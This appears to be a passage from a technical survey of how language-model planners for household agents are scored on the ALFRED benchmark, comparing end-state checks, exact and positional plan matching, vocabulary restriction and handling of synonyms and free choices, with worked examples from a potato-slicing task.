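An agent can make unnecessary changes to the house and still get a full score. It could slice every potato in the kitchen, leave the tap running and drop the knife on the chair, and all four conditions would hold as long as one hot slice was on a counter. *LERa* (2025) counts an episode as successful when all the target objects are in their target positions and states, and the knife's position doesn't matter because it is not a target object. The four conditions also don't require the agent to close the microwave, although the planner's own goals could include closed doors.

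The final state also doesn't show whether the agent repeated an action. Shridhar and colleagues saw their baseline heat the same egg several times, which only the path weighting would penalise. Song, Kil and colleagues point out that an instruction such as "turn around twice" can't be checked from the final state, because the agent ends up facing the way it started. Such instructions are rare in ALFRED, so this limitation matters more for other uses of the method.

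A benchmark can also add checks during the episode. *IS-Bench* (2025), a safety test for household agents, gives each safety condition a trigger that determines when the program checks it. A plan counts as successful and safe only if it reaches the goal and meets every safety condition triggered along the way. A condition could require, for instance, that the agent put the knife down before doing anything else with its hand near a person. However, someone has to write these conditions for each hazard, and the scoring doesn't penalize a plan for a hazard that nobody thought of.

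A more serious weakness for comparing planners is that the score also depends on everything else the agent does. Suppose an agent has Plan A but its mask for the knife is wrong, so it picks up a spoon and never cuts the potato. It may well end with 0 of 4 conditions met. Another agent with Plan B and perfect vision meets 2 of 4. Goal-condition success is then higher for the agent with the worse plan, while task success is 0 for both.

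Researchers have to inspect failed episodes to find the causes, which vary a lot. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) includes a set of ALFRED-based tasks called EB-ALFRED. In a sample of the model GPT-4o's failures on these tasks, 55% were planning errors, 41% reasoning errors and 4% perception errors. *RoboAgent* (2026) reports that about half of a different agent's failures on the same tasks came from failing to locate objects in the image, 18% from misreading the instruction, and 17% from low-level control or quirks of the simulator. The categories differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but a better planner would clearly have helped the first agent more.

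One way to isolate the planner is to make the other parts perfect. *OPEx* (2024) gave its agent the true depth and outlines of objects in place of its own estimates, and its ALFRED scores rose substantially with the planning method unchanged. The controller has no equally simple fix. Song and colleagues, who built LLM-Planner, say they could not fully separate their planner's performance from the choice of controller because they had no perfect controller. They also compared its plans directly with the reference plan. *Socratic Planner* (2024) likewise reports the accuracy of the planned steps separately, to exclude controller malfunctions.

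Checking the end state requires a simulator, the right starting arrangement of objects and a full sequence of low-level actions. A language model that only writes plans doesn't produce those actions, so there is no end state to check until someone connects the plan to a controller or finds another way to run it.

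## Matching a plan exactly against the expert's

Researchers can avoid this work by comparing the written plan directly with the reference plan. A short program can score thousands of plans this way, so it is easy to test many versions of a planner. The agent's vision and controller don't affect the result.

A separate score for planning is most useful on long tasks. Zhai and colleagues also analyzed FLARE's failures by grouping tasks using a threshold on the length of the reference plan. As they raised the threshold from 5 steps to 15, the share of failures due to planning errors rose from about half to nearly all.

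### Comparing plans position by position

With both plans written as (action, object, place) steps, a program checks whether they have the same step in each position. If the reference plan has steps r_1 to r_n and the agent's plan has steps p_1 to p_m, then

Exact match = 1 if m = n and p_i = r_i for every i, and 0 otherwise

Positional accuracy gives partial credit:

Positional accuracy = (number of positions i where p_i = r_i) / n

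The table applies this to the potato example, with a tick where a step equals the reference step in the same position.

| Position | Reference plan | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (go to, table) | (go to, table) ✓ | (go to, table) ✓ |
| 2 | (pick up, knife, table) | (pick up, knife, table) ✓ | (pick up, knife, table) ✓ |
| 3 | (slice, potato, table) | (slice, potato, table) ✓ | (slice, potato, table) ✓ |
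| 4 | (go to, counter) | (put, knife, table) | (go to, counter) ✓ |
| 5 | (put, knife, counter) | (pick up, potato slice, table) | (put, knife, counter) ✓ |
| 6 | (go to, table) | (go to, microwave) | (go to, table) ✓ |
| 7 | (pick up, potato slice, table) | (heat, potato slice, microwave) | (pick up, potato slice, table) ✓ |
| 8 | (go to, microwave) | (go to, counter) | (go to, microwave) ✓ |
| 9 | (heat, potato slice, microwave) | (put, potato slice, counter) | (go to, counter) |
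| 10 | (go to, counter) | – | (put, potato slice, counter) |
| 11 | (put, potato slice, counter) | – | – |
| Matches | | 3 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

Both plans score 0 on exact match, although Plan A succeeds and Plan B leaves the potato raw. Plan A scores 27% by position, and Plan B scores 73%.

This is because Plan A has one step where the reference plan has three, so all its later steps come two positions early. It heats the slice correctly, but in position 7, where the expert is still picking up the slice. Plan B's last steps are also out of place, but only after step 8. Positional accuracy therefore depends heavily on how early a step is missing or added, and hardly at all on whether the difference matters. Edit distance avoids this particular problem because it can realign the later steps.

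The expert plan is known to work, so an exact match is good evidence that the predicted plan works too, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it fails.

### Jansen's planner without vision

Jansen introduced this way of scoring ALFRED plans in 2020, when the best agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks in unseen rooms. He treated planning as translation. His model had to turn the one-sentence goal into the expert's steps without any image of the room. He trained a 325-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on goals paired with reference plans. For comparison, he trained a recurrent neural network (RNN), an older type of model.

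Both models wrote steps as English phrases, such as "put the spoon in the mug", and a program converted each phrase back into an action with up to two arguments. The program also corrected common errors, such as doubled words, before scoring.

Jansen took all his data from ALFRED's training set, which he divided into 7,793 directives for training, 5,661 for development and 7,571 for testing. His "unseen" test cases are therefore new directives, not tasks in ALFRED's unseen rooms. This makes his test easier than it sounds, because the same high-level plans often recur in the dataset.

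He scored every plan under two rules. The strict rule requires every word of an argument to match. The permissive rule requires only one word in common, so "lamp" matches "desk lamp". This avoids penalizing a model for not knowing which kind of lamp is in a room it can't see, but the rule can also accept a different object. The table gives the test results in percent.

| What has to match | RNN, strict | GPT-2, strict | RNN, permissive | GPT-2, permissive |
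|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action, by position | 89.6 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| First argument, by position | 64.8 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 73.8 |
| Second argument, by position | 58.4 | 63.8 | 61.4 | 65.1 |
| Whole step, by position | 60.2 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 69.4 |
| Whole plan | 17.1 | 22.2 | 23.6 | 26.1 |
| Whole plan without its first step | 43.6 | 53.4 | 51.6 | 58.2 |

The 90.8% for actions is less impressive than it looks, because two plans often have the same action in the same position by chance. There are only eight actions, and about half of all steps are walks. Plan A matches the expert's action in 5 of 11 positions, two more than it matches on the whole step, because both plans happen to have a walk in positions 6 and 8.

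The whole-plan score is higher than the whole-step score would suggest. If each step had an independent 65.8% chance of matching, a plan of average length, 7.5 steps, would match in full with probability

0.658^7.5 ≈ 0.04

GPT-2 scored 22.2%. Mismatches must therefore be concentrated in certain plans. This could happen because a single extra or missing step spoils every later position, or because some tasks are harder than others.

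The biggest jump in the table comes from the first step, which usually sends the agent to the first object. Under the strict rule, GPT-2's score rises from 22.2% to 53.4% in the last row, which Jansen describes both as leaving this step out and as giving the model the starting location. If he only left the step out of the comparison, about 31% of all the plans differed from the expert's only in where they began. The expert knew where everything was and GPT-2 did not, so these mismatches are weak evidence of how well it can plan. The scores for separate actions fit this explanation. Under the permissive rule, GPT-2 got 84% of "pick up" steps right, but only 63% of "go to" steps and 66% of "put" steps, which depend more on places.

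Jansen also trained GPT-2 on less data. On the most lenient score, which uses permissive matching and leaves out the first step, GPT-2 fell from 58% to 44% with a tenth of the data and to 8% with a hundredth, which left only four reference plans per task type. More examples probably taught the model how household tasks work, but they also taught it the expert's arbitrary habits, and learning either one raises the exact-match score.

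### What was wrong with 100 mismatched plans

Jansen drew his 100 mismatched plans at random from the development set, taking them from the output of the version of GPT-2 that was given the starting location. The percentages add up to 147 because a plan could have more than one kind of error.

| Kind of error | Share of the 100 plans |
|---|---|
| Wrong location | 45% |
| Wrong object | 4% |
| Later steps out of position because of an extra or missing step | 22% |
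| Extra step that is incorrect | 22% |
| Missing step | 12% |
| Extra step that does no harm | 7% |
| Steps in a different order | 5% |
| Directive at odds with the reference plan | 17% |
| Directive incomplete | 13% |

In one example of a wrong location, the expert slices a lettuce and puts the knife on the countertop before putting the lettuce in the fridge, while GPT-2's plan puts the knife in the microwave. Jansen noticed that the model often stored used cutlery in the microwave or fridge, and traced this to the training data, where the expert often does the same. Such a plan still counts as a mismatch if the expert chose a different spot for that task. Disagreements about where to leave cutlery occurred in 15% of the mismatched plans.

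In an example of steps out of position, the goal is to put a mug with a spoon in the sink. At one point the expert picks up the mug and then puts it in the sink basin, but GPT-2 inserts "go to sink basin" between these steps. The extra walk is harmless, but it causes two mismatches because it moves the correct "put" step one position later.

Some mismatches come from errors in the dataset. One directive mentioned a watering can, but the expert had used a teapot. Another told the agent to put a heated mug in the microwave, but the expert heated the mug and put it in a cabinet. An agent that followed these directives would score 0. Jansen estimates that such problems may account for nearly a third of the errors. On the test set, 41.8% of GPT-2's plans failed to match under his most generous score. If nearly a third of those failures also came from faulty directives, they would make up about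 13% of all plans, and even an excellent planner would probably score well below 100%.

These figures are rough because one person sorted 100 plans from one model. With a sample of that size, the true share of plans with a harmless extra step could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. But the analysis does show that a plan can fail to match either because it leaves out a necessary step, such as cooking the food, or because an annotator was careless.

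### LLM-Planner's accuracy score

LLM-Planner (Song et al., 2022) introduced "high-level planning accuracy", the share of plans that are correct. When the agent makes one plan at the start and keeps it, the plan counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference plan.

LLM-Planner gets its plans from GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, without training it on ALFRED. Each request includes nine worked examples, which a program selects from a pool of 100 because their directives resemble the new one. Each step in these plans pairs an action with one object, while Jansen's steps can have two objects, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable.

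The table shows results, in percent, on validation tasks in unseen rooms. All the planners use the controller and vision of HLSM, an earlier agent. The SayCan planner uses a language model to rank every possible next step, and Song and colleagues gave it a full list of the objects in the room.

| Planner | Input | Plan accuracy | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Planner, fixed plan | Goal only | 28.67 | 11.10 |
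| LLM-Planner, fixed plan | Goal and step-by-step instructions | 43.24 | 14.26 |
| LLM-Planner, replanning | Goal and step-by-step instructions | 46.59–68.31 | 15.36 |
| SayCan | Goal and step-by-step instructions | 37.57 | 9.88 |
| HLSM's own planner, full training data | Goal only | 31.24–70.17 | 18.28 |

With a fixed plan and full instructions, LLM-Planner matched the expert's plan on 43.24% of tasks but completed only 14.26%. Even if every success came from a matching plan, at least two thirds of the matching plans failed during execution. On Heat & Place tasks, the fixed plans matched 36% of the time, while the replanning agent completed only 1.8% of tasks. Song and colleagues blame the object detector, which often failed to recognise the microwave. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish such detection failures from poor planning by GPT-3.

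But higher plan accuracy doesn't reliably mean higher task success, even with the same controller. SayCan's plan accuracy is nine points higher than LLM-Planner's when LLM-Planner is given only the goal, yet SayCan's task success is about one point lower. The difference in success is about ten tasks out of 821 and could be chance, but SayCan's higher plan accuracy still brought no visible gain in task success.

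#### Why the score becomes a range

When the agent fails to carry out an action or takes too long over a step, LLM-Planner prompts GPT-3 to rewrite the rest of the plan. The prompt lists the completed steps and the objects the agent has seen so far. For example, if the agent can't find a potato but has seen a fridge, the new plan may send it to look inside the fridge.

There is then no single plan to compare. The plan also depends on the controller, since an agent that gets stuck more often will replan more often. Song and colleagues therefore report a range. For the lower end, they compare the full generated plan with the reference, whether or not the controller executed it. For the upper end, they use the plan that the controller had successfully executed by the time the task succeeded or failed beyond recovery.

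The upper end, 68.31%, must cover partly executed plans or a smaller set of tasks, but the definition doesn't specify which. If the agent had carried out the expert's whole plan on 68.31% of tasks, nearly all of those tasks would have succeeded, but only 15.36% of all tasks did.

A different problem with HLSM's range is that its lower end, 31.24% in unseen rooms and 38.74% in seen rooms, is identical to HLSM's goal-condition success in the same table. Both figures are very unlikely to match by chance. *Socratic Planner* also lists them as HLSM's goal-condition success, which suggests that the plan accuracies are the doubtful entries.

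Song and colleagues don't explain the repetition. They may have substituted goal-condition success for plan accuracy because HLSM picks one step at a time from its current map and has no complete plan to compare at the start. But when they retrained HLSM on only 100 examples, they reported different values for the two measures, with a goal-condition success of 1.86% and a plan accuracy of 0. A copying error is also possible.

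In either case, exact match can be lower than goal-condition success. Plan B, for example, meets 2 of 4 goal conditions but has an exact match of 0. LLM-Planner's apparent lead over HLSM at the lower end, 46.59% to 31.24%, is therefore not good evidence that it plans better, and HLSM is slightly ahead at the upper end.

#### Choosing a prompt by exact match

Song and colleagues also used plan accuracy to design the prompt, the text they send to GPT-3. For each of the 100 examples, they had GPT-3 write a plan using the other 99 as the pool, then checked it against the reference plan. They compared different punctuation, separators and action names this way, and kept the options that produced the most matches. The procedure required no simulator and no validation data beyond the 100 examples.

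The best version matched 40.59% of the reference plans. When the program picked the nine worked examples at random instead of by similarity, the figure fell to 17.48%. Similar examples no doubt help GPT-3 interpret the task, but they also contain the expert's habits. If an example includes a detour to the counter with the knife, GPT-3 can copy the detour and get a match. A prompt that led it to Plan A would score worse, so choosing prompts by this score rewards imitating the expert as well as planning well.

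### Socratic Planner's sub-goal accuracy

*Socratic Planner* uses a newer model, GPT-4o, which generates questions and answers about the task before producing a plan, without any worked examples. The paper reports "Subgoal ACC", which it describes only as how accurately the planner predicts the sub-goals. The numbers suggest that this score measures whole plans, although its name implies the share of correct steps.

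The table gives the results for fixed plans in unseen validation rooms. The fourth column gives the number of correct plans, reconstructed from the percentages. The last two columns show LLM-Planner's accuracy as each paper reports it.

| Task type | Average steps | Socratic Planner | Implied number of correct plans | LLM-Planner, in *Socratic Planner* | LLM-Planner, in its own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
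| Heat & Place | 12.1 | 39.71% | 54 of 136 | 16.18% | 36% |
| Cool & Place | 9.7 | 68.81% | 75 of 109 | 10.09% | 43% |
| Clean & Place | 7.5 | 78.76% | 89 of 113 | 16.81% | 48.8% |
| Pick Two & Place | 7.3 | 16.05% | 13 of 81 | 12.35% | 39% |
| Stack & Place | 5.0 | 11.01% | 12 of 109 | 11.01% | 38% |
| Pick & Place | 3.4 | 43.00% | 43 of 100 | 16.00% | 51% |
| Examine in Light | 2.3 | 40.46% | 70 of 173 | 36.99% | 44.4% |

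The group sizes add up to 821, the number of directives in the unseen validation set. The correct plans add up to 356, and 356/821 is 43.36%, the same as the overall accuracy in the paper. So each plan was almost certainly scored as either right or wrong as a whole. The arithmetic doesn't show how strict the comparison was, for example whether "lamp" could match "desk lamp".

*Socratic Planner*'s figures for LLM-Planner come to about 19% overall. Song and colleagues' own breakdown averages about 43%, which fits the version with step-by-step instructions, but they reported 28.67% even with only the goal. *Socratic Planner* doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a different version of the language model or a different way of converting the reference plans. A plan accuracy copied from one paper into another's table could therefore be misleading by ten points or more.

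Longer plans were not always harder to match. Clean & Place plans average 7.5 steps and matched 79% of the time, while Examine in Light plans average 2.3 steps and matched 40% of the time. Washing something involves a fixed routine at the sink, so a planner that gets the routine right has most of the plan right. *Socratic Planner* attributes the low scores on Pick Two & Place and Stack & Place to the rule that the agent can hold only one object, which a planner without examples may not account for.

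The paper also gives some evidence in favour of exact matching. Its full planner has a plan accuracy of 43.36% and a task success rate of 14.62%. The figures are 25.94% and 9.00% for a version that skips the self-questioning, and 23.39% and 7.67% for one that uses a standard "think step by step" prompt. The success rate is about a third of plan accuracy for all three, so exact match seems a reasonable guide when a researcher is improving one planner and leaves everything else unchanged. The ratio varied more, from 26% to 39%, across the planners that Song and colleagues tested with fixed plans and SayCan.

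*Socratic Planner* also reports a "Subgoal ACC" of 81.7% from a test with a real robot arm on 60 instructions for moving objects around a table. People judged those plans, so this percentage is hardly comparable to the ALFRED score of the same name.

### Exact match in 2026

Exact match is still in use, often alongside a second check. *GraphThink* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls exact match insufficient because a household task can have several solutions, but still uses it in training. Its ALFRED planner is a language model that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. One part of the reward is 1 if the plan exactly matches the reference, 0.5 if it differs but includes all the critical steps, and 0 otherwise. If the critical steps of the potato task are slicing, heating and putting the slice on the counter, Plan A gets 0.5 and Plan B gets 0. This correctly ranks Plan A above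 Plan B, but the planner must still copy the expert's detour to get the full 1.

The bonus for an exact match seemed to improve the planner's accuracy, from 90.67% to 95.09% in unseen validation rooms and from 72.85% to 86.25% on a new set of longer tasks. To measure this accuracy, Li and colleagues first reject any plan in which a step can't follow the one before it. They accept a remaining plan if it matches the reference exactly and otherwise send it to an LLM judge, so a mismatch alone can't make a plan fail. The full planner reached 96.56% in unseen validation rooms, while the complete agent finished 68.72% of the tasks.

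In *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, Bang, Bae and colleagues (2026) also use agreement as a training signal on ALFRED. They reward their model for the correct action and object at each step, and for the correct order of sub-goals in a plan.

*HEIR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies a robot that helps people in a real home setting, compares less of the plan. Its "Plan EM" requires the same number of phases in the same order, but each phase is just navigation or manipulation. A plan to fetch a cup would match a plan to fetch a plate, so *HEIR* scores objects and locations separately. One model matched 30.27% of the plans from the text of the request alone, 63.51% when it also had the robot's cameras, and 78.11% when the user's view and gaze were added. As with Jansen's starting location, information about the room made a large difference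 to the score.

*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) replaces exact match with a count of how often a plan has the same number of steps as the reference, and a language model's rating of how similar the steps are. The best of three models had the right number of steps in 29 of 30 scenes. If plans were scored on step count alone, any 11 steps would pass for the potato task and Plan A would fail.

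In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) add hazards to ALFRED's kitchens, such as a phone in the sink, and ask models to plan one action at a time. Before each action, they give the model the expert's history, even if the model would have acted differently, so that an early difference doesn't affect later steps. On the potato task, a planner that prefers Plan A would differ from the expert only at step 4. It would then continue from the counter with the knife in its hand, and could match the expert on the other ten steps. A planner that forgets to heat the slice would differ only at step 9. Both would score 10 out of 11, which is fairer to Plan A than 3 out of 11 but doesn't distinguish it from a plan that fails. Exact matching is less of a problem for the hazards themselves, because Torres-Fonseca and colleagues note that at each point only one available action fully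 removes the risk.

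## Differences in wording and in the choice of objects

Two plans can have the same actions in the same order but name different objects. An agent might write "recycle bin" where the reference plan has GarbageCan, the simulator's name for the same thing. It might choose a floor lamp where the expert used a desk lamp. These are different classes of object, and the floor lamp may or may not work for the task. If the goal sentence doesn't say where to leave the knife, the agent might leave it in the sink when the expert left it on the counter.

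| Difference | Agent's plan | Reference plan | Does the agent's plan work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name | recycle bin | GarbageCan | Yes, if the controller can translate the name |
| Another class | floor lamp | DeskLamp | It depends on the goal conditions |
| A free choice | knife in the sink | knife on the counter | Yes |

An exact comparison rejects all three plans. Researchers have mostly tried to solve the naming problem, and some of their solutions also accept plans with the wrong object.

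### Accepting one shared word

Shridhar and colleagues quote a directive to rinse a mug and put it in the "coffee maker". The simulator's class for that object is CoffeeMachine, according to a list of class names on Hugging Face.

The permissive rule Jansen used would accept this pair because the two names share a word. Taken literally, it would also accept "coffee table" for "coffee machine". The table shows the rule's results for other pairs.

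| Agent's plan | Reference plan | Shared word | Permissive rule | Same object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee maker | coffee machine | coffee | match | Yes |
| coffee table | coffee machine | coffee | match | No |
| watering can | garbage can | can | match | No |
| tomato slice | potato slice | slice | match | No |
| butter knife | knife | knife | match | No, but it may serve |
| recycle bin | garbage can | none | mismatch | Yes |
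| couch | sofa | none | mismatch | Yes |

So the rule is too lenient for some pairs and too strict for others. A plan that copies the potato reference but has "butter knife" in place of "knife" in steps 2 and 5 scores 9 out of 11 by position under strict scoring and 11 out of 11 under permissive scoring. The higher score seems fair if a butter knife can cut a potato. But a plan that cuts the potato and then picks up, heats and puts down a "tomato slice" rises from 8 out of 11 to 11 out of 11, and so counts as an exact match even though no step has produced a tomato slice.

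Jansen's results limit how much differences in wording could have affected the scores. Switching from strict to permissive scoring raised GPT-2's whole-plan accuracy by 3.9 points, or about 295 of 7,571 test plans. The RNN gained 6.5 points, or about 490 plans. Some of these plans no doubt named the right object in slightly different words, but Jansen doesn't report how many.

### Restricting the vocabulary

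Another remedy is to prevent the model from writing unknown names. Logeswaran, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Subgoal Planning with Language Models*, did this with GPT-J, an openly available language model, and the older GPT-2 XL. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point their program allowed only tokens that could still lead to a valid step. With seven actions and 80 object types, there were at most 560 possible steps.

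They also removed all walks from the reference plans, partly because the right walks often depend on the layout of the room, which the text may not describe. GPT-J received 22 worked examples and then planned for about 800 validation directives in seen rooms. Invalid names were not the main obstacle, since its first choice matched the reference plan only 36.1% of the time even though every name was valid and it didn't have to predict any walks.

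The reference plan was among GPT-J's ten best candidates 71.1% of the time. In one example, the directive is to put a heated slice of apple on "the white table", and the model's candidates put it on a shelf or a dining table. Both are valid names, so restricting the vocabulary can't rule out either one. Logeswaran and colleagues trained a second model to rank the candidates using information about the room and records of which plans had succeeded there.

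LLM-Planner uses a milder restriction. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Song and colleagues add 0.1 to the scores of all tokens in the allowed vocabulary, which multiplies their odds against other tokens by

e^0.1 ≈ 1.11

This favours names in the vocabulary only slightly, so the model can still write others. Song and colleagues also favour objects the agent has already seen, counting only those its object detector recognises with more than 80% confidence. In their example, an instruction refers to a RecycleBin, but the environment has a GarbageCan. Favouring the objects in the room can lead the model to write GarbageCan. It can also lead the model to replace "lamp" with the particular type of lamp the agent has seen.

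Removing these adjustments lowered LLM-Planner's best plan accuracy on the 100 training examples from 40.59% to 38.10%, a difference of two or three plans. With random worked examples, accuracy fell from 17.48% to 13.43%. Both comparisons suggest that the adjustments help, but are too small to show much about the size of the effect.

Researchers can also put the simulator's object names in the prompt. The planner in *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (2025) receives a line such as "Visible objects: fridge, cabinet, countertop" with its ALFRED task. The model can copy these names, but the list leaves out hidden objects, such as an egg inside the closed fridge. A list of seen objects also makes the plan depend on the agent's vision and on where it has looked, which researchers wanted to avoid by scoring the plan separately.

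A restricted vocabulary can also hide a misunderstanding. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, asked a version of GPT-3.5 to put two oranges on a table in a scene that had none. The model made up two objects, Orange_1 and Orange_2. Anyone checking the output against the list of objects would notice the problem. A model that could only write names from the list might instead put two apples on the table, and its plan would look valid.

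### Mapping free text to the nearest allowed action

Instead of restricting the model, a program can let it write freely and then translate each step. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) does this in VirtualHome, another household simulator, which in this setup has 47,522 allowed actions. A second language model turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that places phrases with similar meanings close together. If u is the embedding of the step that the planner wrote and v is the embedding of an allowed action, their similarity is

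cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The program replaces the written step with the most similar allowed action and gives that action back to the planner, which then writes the next step. The table shows the results for GPT-3's plans.

| | Free text | Mapped to allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that the simulator could execute | 7.79% | 73.05% |
| Plans that people judged correct | 77.86% | 66.13% |

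Mapping made the plans far easier to execute, but people judged fewer of them correct. The nearest allowed action can differ from what the planner meant, and the simulator has no suitable action for some steps. Mapping is still clearly useful for an agent that has to act. If both rows cover the same plans, at most 7.79% of the free-text plans were both executable and correct. After mapping, the share must have been at least

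73.05% + 66.13% − 100% = 39.18%

The mapped plans also overlapped more with plans that people had written for the same tasks, although human judges found the mapped plans correct less often. Some of the gain in overlap probably came from using the same vocabulary as the human-written plans, so greater overlap alone does not show that mapping improved the content of the plans.

The program can also always find a nearest action, even when none is close. Song and colleagues object that such methods assume a reasonable match exists, and that the agent's behaviour is undefined when it doesn't. Requiring a minimum similarity would help, but the cutoff is hard to choose. People use "knife" and "fork" in similar sentences, so their embeddings may be close. A cutoff low enough to accept "recycle bin" for "garbage can" might also accept a fork for a knife.

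### What ALFRED-L tests

Xie and colleagues tested how a model handles names, without comparing plans. They built ALFRED-L, a set of tasks with objects and rooms based on ALFRED, and had GPT-3.5 translate an English instruction into a PDDL goal. The prompt listed the objects in the scene and usually included one worked example. A separate planning program could then find the steps, so the results measure how well the model identifies the goal, not how well it plans.

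In the synonym test, an instruction might be "Put Pencil1 on a couch" in a scene where the couch is named Sofa1. The loose criterion requires the goal to put the right object in the right place. The strict criterion also rejects goals that specify anything about the agent, such as where it should stand. GPT-3.5 passed all 100 cases under both criteria. The paper's discussion calls this result "subpar", which contradicts its table of results.

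Without a worked example, the model passed 98 cases under the loose criterion and 90 under the strict one. The eight extra failures were unrelated to synonyms, because the model had put the right object in the right place each time. Xie and colleagues also asked the model directly whether the scene contained the synonym, such as a couch. It answered wrongly in 48 of the 98 cases where it had produced a correct goal. The model could therefore use a synonym correctly without reliably recognising that it referred to something on the list.

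These results suggest that a language model can handle synonyms fairly easily when it is given the simulator's object names, and models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5. If a current model loses marks for writing "couch", it probably wasn't given those names.

ALFRED-L also includes placement instructions, such as "Put Book5 next to Book4. Do not move Book4." The loose criterion requires both books to end up in the same location, and the strict one also requires Book4 to stay where it was. GPT-3.5 passed 99 of 100 cases under both criteria. When Xie and colleagues left out the sentence about not moving Book4, the model wrote goals that moved both books to a new location. This would put the books next to each other, as instructed, but probably not where the user wanted them.

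For broader instructions, the choice of criterion can greatly change the result. In 20 cases of "Clean up the kitchen", the loose criterion required a clear floor and every object in a place that could hold it, while the strict one also required an empty sink, microwave and oven. GPT-3.5 passed 18 cases under the loose criterion and 7 under the strict one. The instruction doesn't specify whether a cup may stay in the sink, so the lower score partly reflects a decision that Xie and colleagues made for the user.

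ALFRED-L handles some choices of object better than scoring against a stored plan could. For "Cut some fruits and put them on the plate", the rules accept any fruit, so a goal with either an apple or a pear can pass. Writing such rules takes work for each type of task, which may be why the broad instructions have only 20 cases each.

### When another class will do

A synonym list can safely treat "couch" and "sofa" as the same, but some agents also merge different classes. According to *RoboGPT* (2023), an ALFRED agent called Prompter has rules that combine desk lamps with floor lamps and butter knives with knives. This is often sensible, because an agent that finds only a butter knife can try to cut the potato with it instead of searching the kitchen for another knife. *RoboGPT*'s own agent also looks for a substitute when it can't find the target, but only after it has gathered a lot of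 information about the room.

The same rules would be risky in a scoring program. None of the four goal conditions in the potato task involves a knife, so a butter knife is as good as a knife provided the simulator lets it slice. But a lamp can be part of the goal. The task of examining an alarm clock has DeskLamp as a stored parameter, and switching on a floor lamp would fail if the final check requires that class. Whether two classes are interchangeable therefore depends on the step, so a scorer would need a separate list of substitutes for each action.

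A substitute object can also work in the simulator but violate the directive. If someone asks for a potato cut with the butter knife, using the chef's knife is a mistake, even though the slices come out the same and the plan would still meet ALFRED's goal conditions.

### When the agent has the wrong object

Choosing a different object is clearly an error if the directive identifies the right one. Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), in *REI-Bench*, studied how easily this happens when people speak less precisely. They started with six of ALFRED's seven task types and kept only tasks that one planner had completed with clear instructions. They then used a language model to add a conversation before each instruction and replace names with vaguer expressions such as "it". This produced 2,700 examples at nine levels of difficulty.

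The harder versions also contain distractions. For example, a conversation about someone called Mrs. Rose could mislead a planner in a room that contains a rose. Other versions leave out some of the information needed to work out what the speaker means.

Jiang and colleagues tested four planning methods with six language models, most of them small enough to run on robots. Vague references reduced task success by 7.4% to 36.9%. In one case, the planner handled "potato" correctly but chose a plate when the instruction said "the heated one". The model could identify what the phrase referred to when asked explicitly. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the instruction clearly before planning, which worked better than the other prompting methods they tried.

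A scorer should count the plate as wrong, because accepting any object that can go on a counter would hide the failure that *REI-Bench* was designed to measure. When a description picks out one object, the scorer should likewise accept only that object. In ALFRED-L, "Move KeyChain1 to the box with three books" has one correct box, and GPT-3.5 chose it in 74 of 100 cases. With two books instead of three, it succeeded in 96. Comparing only object classes would miss these errors, because the right and wrong destinations are both boxes.

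Other directives are ambiguous. *RoboGPT* counts more than 20% of ALFRED's goal sentences as ambiguous or incorrect. A person given such an instruction might ask what it meant. Jiang and colleagues list a dataset, DialFRED, with 53,000 questions and answers about household tasks for training agents to ask such questions. But an agent that asks instead of guessing gets no credit when a program compares its plan with a single reference.

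### Guessing the expert's free choices

The potato goal doesn't mention the knife, so a better understanding of English wouldn't help an agent predict where the expert left it. Seeing the room would narrow the options, but not to one, because the table, the counter and the sink might all be within reach.

A model given only the goal has to guess where a knife starts and where to leave it. A camera can show the starting place, and step-by-step instructions can specify both places.

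Suppose the expert leaves the knife on the counter in 50% of similar tasks, on the table in 30% and in the sink in 20%. Even a model that has learned these frequencies perfectly can match the expert at most half the time, by always choosing the counter. If it picks places at random in the same proportions, it does worse:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

This difference can affect published results. Jansen had GPT-2 choose randomly among all but the least likely tokens, while Song and colleagues set GPT-3 to give its most likely answer. With the made-up frequencies above, a model with the same knowledge of the expert's habits would match the expert 38% of the time with Jansen's setting and 50% with Song and colleagues', although the knife ends up somewhere acceptable every time.

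Several free choices lower the limit further. If the model can also guess the knife's starting place correctly in at most 60% of tasks, and the two choices are independent, its exact-match score can't exceed 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Adding a camera that shows where the knife is could raise this limit to 50%, even if the model learned nothing more about cooking potatoes.

### Leaving some choices open

A scorer could avoid this penalty by replacing the expert's free choices with variables. In the potato plan, steps 4 and 5 would become

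(go to, x), (put, knife, x), where x can be any suitable place for a knife

The two steps need to share the variable. If the scorer accepted any place in each step separately, it would accept a plan in which the agent walks to the sink and then tries to put the knife on a counter across the room. The table compares the two approaches with exact matching.

| Agent's steps 4 and 5 | Exact match | Any place in each step | Shared variable |
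|---|---|---|---|
| Go to counter, put knife on counter | accept | accept | accept |
| Go to sink, put knife in sink | reject | accept | accept |
| Go to sink, put knife on counter | reject | accept | reject |

The scorer could treat the counter in steps 10 and 11 the same way. In a comparison by identifier, y could stand for any counter in the room. If the directive asked for the counter to the right of the sink, y could stand only for that counter.

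A program could find many of the choices that a task leaves open. ALFRED stores each task's target object and destination, and the place where the agent leaves the knife is neither. But someone would still have to decide which places are suitable. In the potato task, the scorer would have to exclude the microwave, where Jansen's GPT-2 often left used knives, because the agent needs it a few steps later. The microwave might be acceptable in a task that only involves slicing.

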